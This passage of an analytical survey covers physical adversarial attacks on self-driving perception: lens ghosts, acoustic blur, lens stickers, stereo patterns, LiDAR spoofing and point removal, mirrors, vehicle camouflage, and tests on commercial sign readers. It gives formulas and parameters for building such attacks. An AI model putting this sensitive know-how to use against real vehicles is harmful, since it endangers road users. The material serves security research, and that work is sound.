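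Bright light entering a lens reflects between the pieces of glass inside it and forms faint copies of the light source, called ghosts. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes using these ghosts to put a pattern into the picture from a distance. The camera's automatic exposure helps the attacker because it darkens the whole picture to compensate for the bright source, which makes the ghost stand out. The pattern can create a false object or change how a real one looks.

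Sound can disturb a picture as well. Many cameras steady the image using a motion sensor, and sound at a suitable pitch can shake the sensor's tiny moving parts. The stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. TPatch (2023) combines this blur with a printed patch that is harmless until the sound starts. If B is the blur, y the correct answer and y* the attacker's, the patch p roughly solves

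$$\min_p\; J(f(p),y)+\lambda\,J(f(B(p)),y^*),$$

where λ sets the balance between staying harmless and working when triggered. Its designers report that it worked in simulation and in the real world, on three detectors and eight classifiers. They could trigger it for one passing car and leave it inactive for the rest. It still requires a patch in view, a camera that steadies its images in this way, and enough sound at the sensor. In open air, sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles.

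### Stickers, scratches and tape on the sensor

An attacker with access to the camera can put a sticker over part of the lens. The sticker is far out of focus, so each printed dot appears as a soft, translucent blob and fine detail is lost. Li and colleagues (2019) optimised the positions and colours of such dots so that a classifier gave objects of one type a chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time. Zolfi and colleagues (2021) designed a translucent patch to hide stop signs while leaving other objects detectable. It prevented detection of 42.3% of the signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. Both attacks succeeded less often than the best stickers placed on signs, but a single lens patch affects every stop sign the car passes.

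Scratches on the camera's cover can have a similar effect on networks that estimate distance. The scratches scatter bright light into streaks across the picture. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the light came from the lights of the vehicle ahead, and the error in estimated distance reached 32%, which would be more than 6 m for a car 20 m away. With that vehicle's lights off, the scratches had almost no effect.

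A second camera with a clean cover did not help. In one test, a commercial stereo camera measured a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away, although only one of its two views was contaminated. None of the image-cleaning methods tested removed the effect, and in daylight two left 30% to 45% of the shift. Training the network on scratched images also failed once the researchers redesigned the scratches for the retrained network.

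Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a perspective-shift attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular tape over a camera or LiDAR. The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. If a film bent all the light by 2°, an object 30 m ahead would appear about 1 m to one side, which is enough to make a parked car appear to be in the wrong lane. Laskov gives no success rates or test distances. The attacker must touch the car, and inspecting the sensor before a journey would reveal the tape, although Laskov doubts that many owners look.

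### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance by matching the same detail in two pictures taken side by side. The shift between its two positions, called the disparity, gives the distance

$$Z=\frac{F\,B}{\delta},$$

where F is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and δ the disparity in pixels. With F = 1,000 and cameras 12 cm apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means 12 m. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 6 and 14 match just as well, and they give 20 m and 8.6 m.

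The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns misled every stereo sensor, conventional algorithm and neural network that its researchers tested with two Japanese universities. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, near enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no distances, light levels or success rates, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the danger on a road.

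Earlier results support the team's view that the matching step is the weakness. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches on nine stereo networks and found that patterns optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly, while a search through simple, structured patterns worked better. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture fooled networks digitally but performed poorly when printed, and that adding regular gaps between the copies made the attack stronger. The Florida team's defences also act on the matching step. For conventional algorithms, the team wrote software that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the algorithm from choosing a wrong match.

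An attacker can also create a false match with light. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two light sources produce a glowing disc in each camera's picture, and the algorithm pairs the discs as if they were one object. This phantom obstacle let the researchers influence a drone's flight continuously and at long range.

### How a false echo moves a point

Light covers about 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so a LiDAR echo that arrives after a time t comes from a distance of

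$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2},$$

or 15 m for 100 nanoseconds. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the scanner records each echo as a point with a position and a brightness, and that it accepts a stranger's pulse as readily as its own. Attackers can use such pulses to add or remove objects.

The simplest way to add points is to record the scanner's pulse and send it back. The attacker can't send the copy until the pulse arrives, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker. For an attacker 20 m away to create a false object at 5 m, the false echo must reach the scanner 33 nanoseconds after it fires, but the pulse takes 67 nanoseconds just to reach the attacker. A synchronised attack avoids this limit by predicting where and when the scanner will fire next. Many recent scanners vary their timing at random, which makes the prediction practically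 impossible.

A synchronised attacker removes an object by replacing the object's echoes with ones that place its points far away, or so close that the scanner discards them. High-frequency removal needs no prediction. The attacker floods the scanner with strong pulses that override the true echoes and scatter the object's points at random.

Some newer scanners resist the flood with pulse fingerprinting. They seem to fire pulses in pairs, with a gap that changes each time, and to reject echoes whose gap is wrong. If the scanner tolerates an error of τ and the attacker's pulses are s apart, the share of false echoes that it accepts is roughly

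$$\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{s}\right).$$

Pulses spaced at five times the tolerance would succeed about 20% of the time. Firing faster raises the success rate but overheats the laser, which makes its pulses weaker than the true echoes.

### From the bench to the road

Manufacturers added both features to stop scanners interfering with each other, but the scanners in early attacks had neither. Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could create false points at a range of 1 m. Shin and colleagues extended the range to 5 m in 2017 and placed false points much nearer the scanner. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to place a false obstacle just in front of the car, in what they describe as the first security study of LiDAR perception in autonomous vehicles. By 2023 other teams had reached 15 m, but no test involved a target approaching at more than 5 km/h.

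*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported tests at up to 60 km/h and from up to 110 m away. Aiming had been the main obstacle, since an error of 1° misses by 1.7 m at 100 m. The researchers aimed with the help of an infrared camera, which can detect the light a LiDAR must emit to work. They also developed an adaptive form of high-frequency removal, which fires only while the scanner sweeps across the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool in between. On two scanners with fingerprinting, the ordinary version removed at most about 20% of the points indoors, while the adaptive version removed 100% on one and 96% on the other.

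For the road test, a person drove a car with a scanner on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. The attack came from the roadside, 10 m from the pedestrian. The researchers used ordinary removal on a Livox Horizon and adaptive removal on a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The results at 60 km/h were:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected, no attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected, no attack | AT128: attack success |
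|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong evidence. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and almost never with it. Sato and colleagues put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 m, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 m would have no margin. However, each detection rate rests on few measurements. A scanner that completes ten scans a second makes only about six while the car covers 10 m at 60 km/h, or about 24 over the four runs.

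The AT128 result is weaker than its success rates suggest. If success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack had no effect between 20 and 30 m, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without it. Within 10 m, the figures would mean that the attack made the pedestrian easier to detect, so small samples or a difference in counting may have distorted them. Beyond 40 m, the attack hid the pedestrian completely. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rates at shorter range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes missed the scanner's light and so did not trigger the attack.

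They also tested false objects at 60 km/h, on an older Velodyne scanner with a predictable firing pattern. They placed a ghost wall of about 1,000 points in front of the car when it was 20 to 30 m away. Unlike removal, this attack might need to work for only a few scans, because a single false detection could cause hard braking.

In the last experiment, open-source driving software controlled a small vehicle with the same type of scanner. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there while the attack continued. Both tests took place at night. The software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, not with a neural network, so the attack can cause a crash without exploiting a weakness in a trained model. But no test combined high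 speed with software in control, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections.

The equipment could aim only from side to side, and the attacker had to know the scanner's height, so a hill or an uneven road could make the attack fail. Removal also leaves a random scatter of points that should be easy to recognise, and a car could respond by slowing down. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers both these attacks and their detection. According to the review *SoK* (2025), a removal attack leads to a collision only if it continues uninterrupted at close range and the car relies on LiDAR more than on its other sensors.

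### Mirrors and false shadows

Attackers can also mislead a LiDAR without emitting anything. The scanner calculates each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 10 m ahead deflects the pulse to a wall 5 m to the side, the echo returns along the same path and the scanner records a point 15 m straight ahead, behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can add objects to the scan in this way or remove real ones. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting do not prevent this, because the echo is the scanner's own pulse. Geometry limits the attack, since the angle at which the mirror must face changes as the car moves.

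*MirrorDrift* (2026) moves mirrors to mislead vehicles that estimate their position by comparing successive scans. The false points prevent the scans from matching correctly, so the estimated position drifts from the true one.

*Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, shows that a shiny sheet on the road can make a detector report an object that isn't there. A solid object blocks the laser scanner's pulses and leaves a gap in the ground points behind it, and detectors learn to associate such gaps with objects. The sheet also leaves a gap, because it reflects the pulses away from the scanner. The researchers tested the attack at 1 to 14 m and propose a check that they say stopped it every time. Even at 14 m, a car travelling at 60 km/h would be too close to stop before reaching the false obstacle, however hard it braked.

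## Studies with rendered scenes and driving simulators

A camouflage pattern that covers a car has to work from every side, in sun and shade, and at many distances. Testing one outdoors means painting or wrapping a vehicle and photographing it many times. In *DTA*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe fully physical experiments as extremely time-consuming and expensive, and they built only two one-tenth-scale model cars for their own real-world test. Road tests of driving software also risk a crash. Researchers therefore mostly use simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program that renders scenes with the video-game engine Unreal Engine. In a simulator, they can repeat a scene exactly and change only the paint. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) rendered 14,400 images to test a single pattern, while the real-world test in *DTA* used about 80 photographs of each model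 car.

### From the texture to the detector and back

In computer graphics, a car is a mesh of small triangles with a flat picture, the texture, wrapped around it. A renderer calculates how the car looks from a given camera position. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, describe the path from texture to detector as

$$O=R(M,T;\theta),\qquad I'=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot I,\qquad b=F(I').$$

The renderer R draws the mesh M with texture T from camera position θ to produce an image O of the car. The mask m, which is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, is then used to paste the car into the scene I, giving the combined image I′. The detector F outputs boxes and scores b for I′.

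Let J measure how confidently the detector finds the car. To lower J, the attacker needs to know how it depends on each cell of the texture, which the chain rule gives:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial I'}\cdot\frac{\partial I'}{\partial O}\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}.$$

The first factor comes from the detector, as in a digital attack. The second is the mask, which discards every pixel outside the car. The third comes from the renderer. For example, suppose a pixel on a shaded door takes 70% of its colour from one texture cell and the shade halves its brightness. Raising the cell's value by 10 raises the pixel's by 3.5, so the cell receives 0.35 times that pixel's gradient, plus a share of the gradient from every other pixel in which it appears. The attacker changes the texture slightly, renders new views and repeats the calculation, as in EOT.

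Ordinary renderers don't provide the third factor because some of their steps, such as deciding which triangle covers a pixel, are all-or-nothing and have no usable gradient. A differentiable renderer replaces those steps with smooth approximations.

### Vehicle camouflage from CAMOU to ACTIVE

CAMOU, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, used a simulator that does not provide gradients, so the team trained a second network, the clone, to imitate both the painting of the car and the detector's response to it. The attacker uses the clone's gradients to improve the pattern, then repeats the pattern over the bodywork. Any error in the clone can misdirect the optimisation. Wu and colleagues (2020) instead searched for patterns with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients.

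FCA computes gradients through a differentiable renderer and covers all of a car's painted surfaces, leaving out the glass, tyres and lights. DAS, an earlier attack that used the same kind of renderer, covered only the roof, bonnet and doors. FCA optimised its texture against YOLOv3 on 12,500 simulated images. In digital tests, it lowered the share of cars that YOLOv5 correctly detected from 92% to 32%, while CAMOU lowered it to 74%.

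FCA's renderer draws only the car, and the pasted car casts no shadow and reflects nothing around it. DTA addresses this with a network that learns from the game engine how a repainted car would look. For training, the researchers rendered the same car in the same position in 50 plain colours. The network takes one of these pictures and calculates four layers that represent the light, shadow and material. It then combines these layers with the new texture by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The part that calculates the layers never receives the new texture, so it can't memorise colours.

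In the simulator, DTA lowered the average precision of the detector EfficientDet-D0 from 0.98 to 0.34. A random pattern lowered it to 0.62, so more than half of the drop needed no optimisation. YOLOv4's average precision was 0.76 under DTA, almost the same as the 0.77 under the genetic algorithm.

DTA projects its pattern onto the car in a simple way that distorts it on curved parts. ACTIVE instead uses triplanar mapping, which projects the texture T from three perpendicular directions and blends the results according to how the surface faces. In its usual form, the colour at a point (x, y, z) whose surface direction is n is

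$$\frac{|n_x|\,T(y,z)+|n_y|\,T(x,z)+|n_z|\,T(x,y)}{|n_x|+|n_y|+|n_z|}.$$

A door faces sideways, so nearly all its colour comes from the sideways projection. The formula doesn't depend on any particular car's texture map, which let the researchers optimise one pattern on five car models at once.

ACTIVE also changes the objective, because lowering only the "car" score may leave the vehicle detected as a truck. It minimises −log(1 − s), where s is the highest detection score of any class among boxes that closely match the vehicle. This should stop the detector from finding any object there. Another penalty draws the colours towards the most common ones in the background. In tests with individual parts of the method removed, however, most of the improvement came from the new mapping and random changes to the rendered images, and little came from the new objective.

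ACTIVE also took patterns from earlier attacks and re-rendered them in Unreal Engine. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for the car, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Pattern | In the attack's own renderer | In Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | – | 99.6% |
| DAS | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| FCA | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE | 1.3% | 7.3% |

FCA lost most of its effect when tested in a different renderer. The researchers attribute this to reflections from the car's metallic paint, which covered the pattern and which FCA's own renderer could not represent. The comparison favours DTA and ACTIVE, whose networks were trained to imitate Unreal Engine. Even so, a success rate measured in a single renderer may depend on what that renderer leaves out.

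In a larger test from many camera positions, YOLOv3's average precision was 70.0% with a random pattern and 60.3% with ordinary camouflage. Precision was 59.2% with CAMOU, which was barely more effective than ordinary camouflage, and 76.9% with FCA, which was less effective than the random pattern. It fell to 33.3% with DTA and 19.5% with ACTIVE.

Newer methods continue to improve the renderer. *RAUCA* (2024) returns to a texture map fitted to one vehicle so that the pattern lands accurately on the bodywork. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, adding several kinds of weather. They report better results than earlier methods on six detectors, in simulation and in the real world. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) pairs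 a renderer that supplies gradients with one that models light more faithfully. *R-PGA* (2026) uses relightable 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many soft coloured blobs and allows the lighting to change.

Liu and colleagues, who improved transfer by choosing dissimilar surrogate detectors, also found that optimisation tends to concentrate the adversarial effect in small areas such as the front and rear of the car. They hid parts of the pattern during optimisation to spread the effect over the whole surface. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead edits photographs so that the car blends into its surroundings. It reports less conspicuous camouflage that transfers to other detectors and to the physical world, but acknowledges that the method doesn't model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

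### From rendered cars to model cars

The FCA, DTA and ACTIVE teams also tested their camouflage on model cars. The FCA team printed its pattern on paper, stuck it to a toy car and took 144 photographs. The other two used 1:10 scale models of a Tesla. The table gives the share of cars correctly detected for FCA and average precision for DTA and ACTIVE, all in per cent.

| Attack and detector | Simulated, plain | Simulated, camouflaged | Model, plain | Model, camouflaged |
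|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, YOLOv5 | 92.1 | 32.1 | 100 | 65.3 |
| FCA, Faster R-CNN | 86.0 | 34.0 | 88.9 | 24.3 |
| FCA, SSD | 81.5 | 28.7 | 78.5 | 29.2 |
| FCA, Mask R-CNN | 89.2 | 30.8 | 96.5 | 29.2 |
| DTA, EfficientDet-D0 | 98 | 34 | 94 | 34 |
| ACTIVE, YOLOv3 | 90.7 | 19.5 | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| ACTIVE, YOLOv7 | 92.5 | 41.6 | 95.0 | 48.8 |

In six of the seven comparisons, the simulated and physical results for the camouflaged car differ by less than 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that a pattern optimised on a rendered car can still work after it is printed and photographed. None of the three teams painted a full-size car, so it is still unclear how the pattern would perform on one. A photographer stands close to a scale model, so there is little haze between the camera and the pattern. The printed paper may also have contributed to FCA's strong results, because it reflects much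 less light than the metallic paint that made the same pattern fail in Unreal Engine.

In their physical tests, DTA and ACTIVE compared the camouflaged model car only with a plain one. Since a random pattern produced more than half of DTA's effect on EfficientDet-D0 in the simulator, part of the effect measured with the model car may come from its unusual colours. Weak attacks are even harder to confirm physically, as Shrestha and colleagues found with their roof decals.

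### Changing the shape of an object

A laser scanner (LiDAR) can't detect a colour pattern the way a camera does, so attackers change the object's shape instead. Tu and colleagues (2020) designed an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the whole car from LiDAR detectors. They started with a simple mesh, calculated where the scanner's beams would hit it and added those points to recorded scans. They then moved the corners of the mesh to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there. The same shape hid different vehicles in 80% of cases.

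The spacing of the scanner's beams limits how much of an object's shape it can capture. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, neighbouring points on a surface 20 m away are about 7 cm and 14 cm apart. An object 70 cm square returns about 50 points at that distance and about 12 at 40 m. A ridge 3 cm wide can fall between the beams, and a small movement of the car changes which parts they hit. A robust adversarial shape must therefore rely on broad surfaces that the beams still hit when the car moves.

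### Distance from a single camera

A network can estimate distance from one camera using cues such as the apparent size of objects and their position on the road. Earlier physical attacks on these networks used flat patches, which changed the estimate only in a small area and stopped working from other viewpoints. 3D2Fool (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers a vehicle with a texture optimised for different vehicle types and for conditions that include rain and fog. Printed textures on model vehicles caused errors of more than 10 m in estimated distance.

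An error of that size matters most at short range. If a car 15 m ahead appears to be 25 m away, the vehicle behind it has 10 m less room to brake than it appears to have. Whether this leads to a collision depends on what else the driving software uses, such as radar or a separate detector.

### Benchmarks

Attacks are hard to compare when every team uses its own cars, scenes and renderer. Shared test sets are scarce, and the survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues counts nine papers on simulators and five on datasets.

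REAP (2023) puts digital patches on over 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign, it stores the changes in shape and brightness needed to make a patch look as if it was on the sign when the photograph was taken. Only the patch is rendered, while the background, camera and weather are real. Its designers concluded that patches may be less dangerous than earlier work suggested, and that success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions. REAP cannot reproduce printing errors.

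PADetBench (2024) renders complete scenes and compares up to 20 attacks on 48 detectors. It tests every attack from the same views and under the same lighting, which no outdoor experiment could guarantee.

PAN (2023) measures how natural an attacked object looks, which detectors can't do. The dataset contains pictures from driving scenes, with people's ratings and records of where they looked. The ratings depended on the surroundings as well as the pattern, so the same pattern may look ordinary in one street and strange in another.

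### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the detector's output controls the simulated car, and the car's movement determines what its sensors record next. The test can therefore record collisions and traffic violations as outcomes. *Adv3D* (2023) attacks the whole loop by changing the shape of another road user. It sums a score for the driving system's behaviour over the entire scenario, including its planned path, steering and braking, so a missed detection counts only if it makes the driving worse.

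In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks could make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away, and calculated the detection rate in nine distance ranges. In a simulator, a car then approached an ordinary sign while the software randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, planner and controller that included parts of two real driving systems, Baidu Apollo and OpenPilot.

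The car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), although the attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. The 71.2% figure is misleading because it is the mean of the miss rates in the nine ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. An unaltered sign would have a success rate of 66.4% by the same calculation.

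The other attacks also worked best at long range, but the car only needs to detect the sign before it has to brake. The tracker helps because it remembers a sign until the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability q, the chance that it misses a given run of R frames is q^R. With R = 6, this chance is 5% for a miss rate of 60% and 89% for a miss rate of 98%. With R = 40, it is 45% for a miss rate of 98%.

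Wang, Luo and colleagues identified two faults in how the earlier attackers had used EOT. The attackers had sampled all sizes of the sign equally often. For a sign of width L and a camera with focal length f that takes η frames per second, a car moving at constant speed v records the following number of frames per unit of the sign's size s in the image:

$$\frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}.$$

A sign appears 30 pixels wide four times as often as it appears 60 pixels wide. The attackers had also spent effort on distances at which the car could no longer stop. The researchers corrected both faults, printed new signs and repeated the test, including only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

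| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original design | Violations, corrected design |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE is a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. The 10% figure required an extra smoothness penalty. Each percentage comes from ten runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the rise from 0% to 100% is not. The original attacks failed because of their design, so their failure doesn't mean that driving software is safe.

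The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, it needs about 20 m to stop if it decelerates at 6 m/s², but 36 m at 3.4 m/s². At the lower rate, the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

The researchers also tested the adversarial T-shirt by digitally inserting its pattern into videos of a pedestrian, rather than having someone wear it. Even the original design led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the corrected one in 82%. So an attack designed only to fool a detector can cause a crash in this simulation.

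Replacing the simulator's camera images with detection rates measured on a road is a good way to avoid the weaknesses of rendering, but it treats each frame as independent. Real detectors miss the sign in runs of consecutive frames, which would make the tracker drop the sign more often, so the test may understate the danger. Wang, Luo and colleagues had full access to the detectors, and they acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

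### Painted obstacles

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, studied the opposite error, in which a car detects an obstacle that isn't there. They used anamorphic art, a picture that looks distorted on the road but like a solid object from one position. To make an object of width w and height h appear at distance d from a camera at height H, the marking must have a length and a far-edge width of

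$$\frac{d\,h}{H-h}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{w\,H}{H-h}.$$

An illusion 1 m high and 1.8 m wide, seen from 8 m away by a camera 1.5 m above the road, needs a marking 16 m long and 5.4 m wide at its far end. That is wider than a normal lane and hard to overlook. An illusion as high as the camera would need an infinitely long marking.

Shuvo and Hossain chose the picture using YOLOv2 and tested it on four other detectors in CARLA. Faster R-CNN detected a false vehicle in every frame at 9 m or less, YOLOv5 and SSD did so at 7 m or less, and RetinaNet did so only at 6 m. Rain weakened the attack. Shuvo and Hossain argue that the car has too little time to react safely, but the real danger is that it brakes for a vehicle that isn't there and a following car hits it. Full braking over the last 8 m would slow the car from 30 mph (48 km/h) to about 33 km/h. The experiment measured how often the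 detectors misread frames. It did not test whether the car braked or caused a collision.

A separate simulation of cars that warn each other by radio assumed that a false obstacle triggers emergency messages at ten times the normal rate. The worst delay between safety updates rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120. These figures describe the radio congestion that would result if cars sent warnings based on one camera alone. A car that first checked for the obstacle with radar or LiDAR would detect a flat road and have no reason to send a warning.

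## Tests on commercial cars and cameras

Companies that sell cars and cameras seldom publish the neural networks inside them. Researchers who test these products usually see only what a user sees, such as a speed limit on the dashboard, so they have to build the attack on another network and transfer it to the product. The tests are few and small, but they include the manufacturer's camera, its image processing and the software that decides what to show the driver, which most academic experiments leave out.

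### Lane markings and speed signs

In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported weaknesses in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) summarises. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing a noise pattern on a screen in front of the car. It also found that heavy blurring could make the software miss a lane marking, and that stickers on the road might make it detect a lane that wasn't there. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving. In 2021 Takami Sato and colleagues designed a road-surface patch to mislead OpenPilot's lane-centring function. Because OpenPilot is open-source, an attacker can compute a pattern directly on the network that guides the car.

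Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics supplier Harman, tested speed limit signs on an unnamed production car. They used EOT to compute patterns on their own sign classifiers, and kept the patterns to shades of grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to the car. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they displayed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from many positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it reliably, and the researchers printed some of these at full size.

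They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past both altered and ordinary signs. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. This is good evidence that a pattern can transfer to a commercial product. However, the altered signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so a typical adversarial sign would probably do worse.

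The rate also depends on what the team counted as a success. They included signs that made the sign reader show the false limit they had chosen, and signs that unexpectedly made it freeze for about a minute. If it showed nothing, they counted a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response, although the same outcome would be a success in a hiding attack.

### Four cars on a car park roof

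A test on one unnamed car can't show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports what it describes as the first large-scale measurement on commercial sign readers. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They don't say which results belong to which model.

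The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars. They chose three published methods that had fooled unfamiliar networks in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers (RP2), a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues (SIB) and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues (FTE). None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original designers. Their versions performed about as well as the published ones, or better, in the original test conditions.

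The researchers computed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN. They then drove the cars towards the altered signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h) and three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the driver's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign but on passing a speed limit sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations. The table gives the number of successful runs.

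| Attack | Computed on | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

All the cars read the ordinary signs correctly every time. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run and the rest never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against car 2's stop-sign recognition, and the same attacks had no effect on that car when computed for speed limit signs. In the original papers, the three attacks had fooled unfamiliar networks 51.6% of the time on average. FTE had a reported transfer rate of 89.8% and a reported success against one commercial car,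 but it failed on all four cars here.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but exact confidence limits can be calculated in such cases. At 95% confidence, a pattern that succeeds in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. The low overall success rate is better supported than any single entry in the table, because the failures recurred across different cars, signs and attacks.

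The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test. The estimate therefore assumes that all of a brand's models use the same sign reader, so "at least" isn't justified. The researchers could rule out that the failures came from the cars looking the signs up on a map, because no map records a temporary sign on a car park roof.

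### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' software protected them by storing signs it had detected. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited between 20 seconds and a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every trial. An ordinary object tracker could not explain this, because it retains objects for only two or three seconds. Car 1 never retained the sign, even after the shortest wait.

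The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has passed that location. The trackers in the closed-loop simulations drop a sign after a certain number of missed frames, so a hiding attack can still succeed if it starts after the sign has been detected. With spatial memorisation, a hiding attack has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car has passed it. An appearing attack has to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign.

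Suppose that the car gets ten independent looks at a sign, each long enough for it to memorise what it detects. A pattern that hides the sign at 90% of looks succeeds throughout the approach with probability

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%.$$

A pattern that produces a false sign at only 10% of looks succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

An attack that seems nine times weaker when measured look by look is therefore almost twice as likely to succeed.

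Real frames aren't independent, so if one look fails, the next probably will too. This helps a hiding attack and hinders an appearing one. If all ten looks had the same result, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent frames.

### A success rate for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned the argument into two formulas that other researchers can apply without buying cars. Let d be the distance over which the detector normally finds the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) looks. Researchers usually divide the distance into n equal ranges and measure the success rate in each. If fᵢ is the rate for hiding in range i and gᵢ the rate for appearing, the system-level rates are

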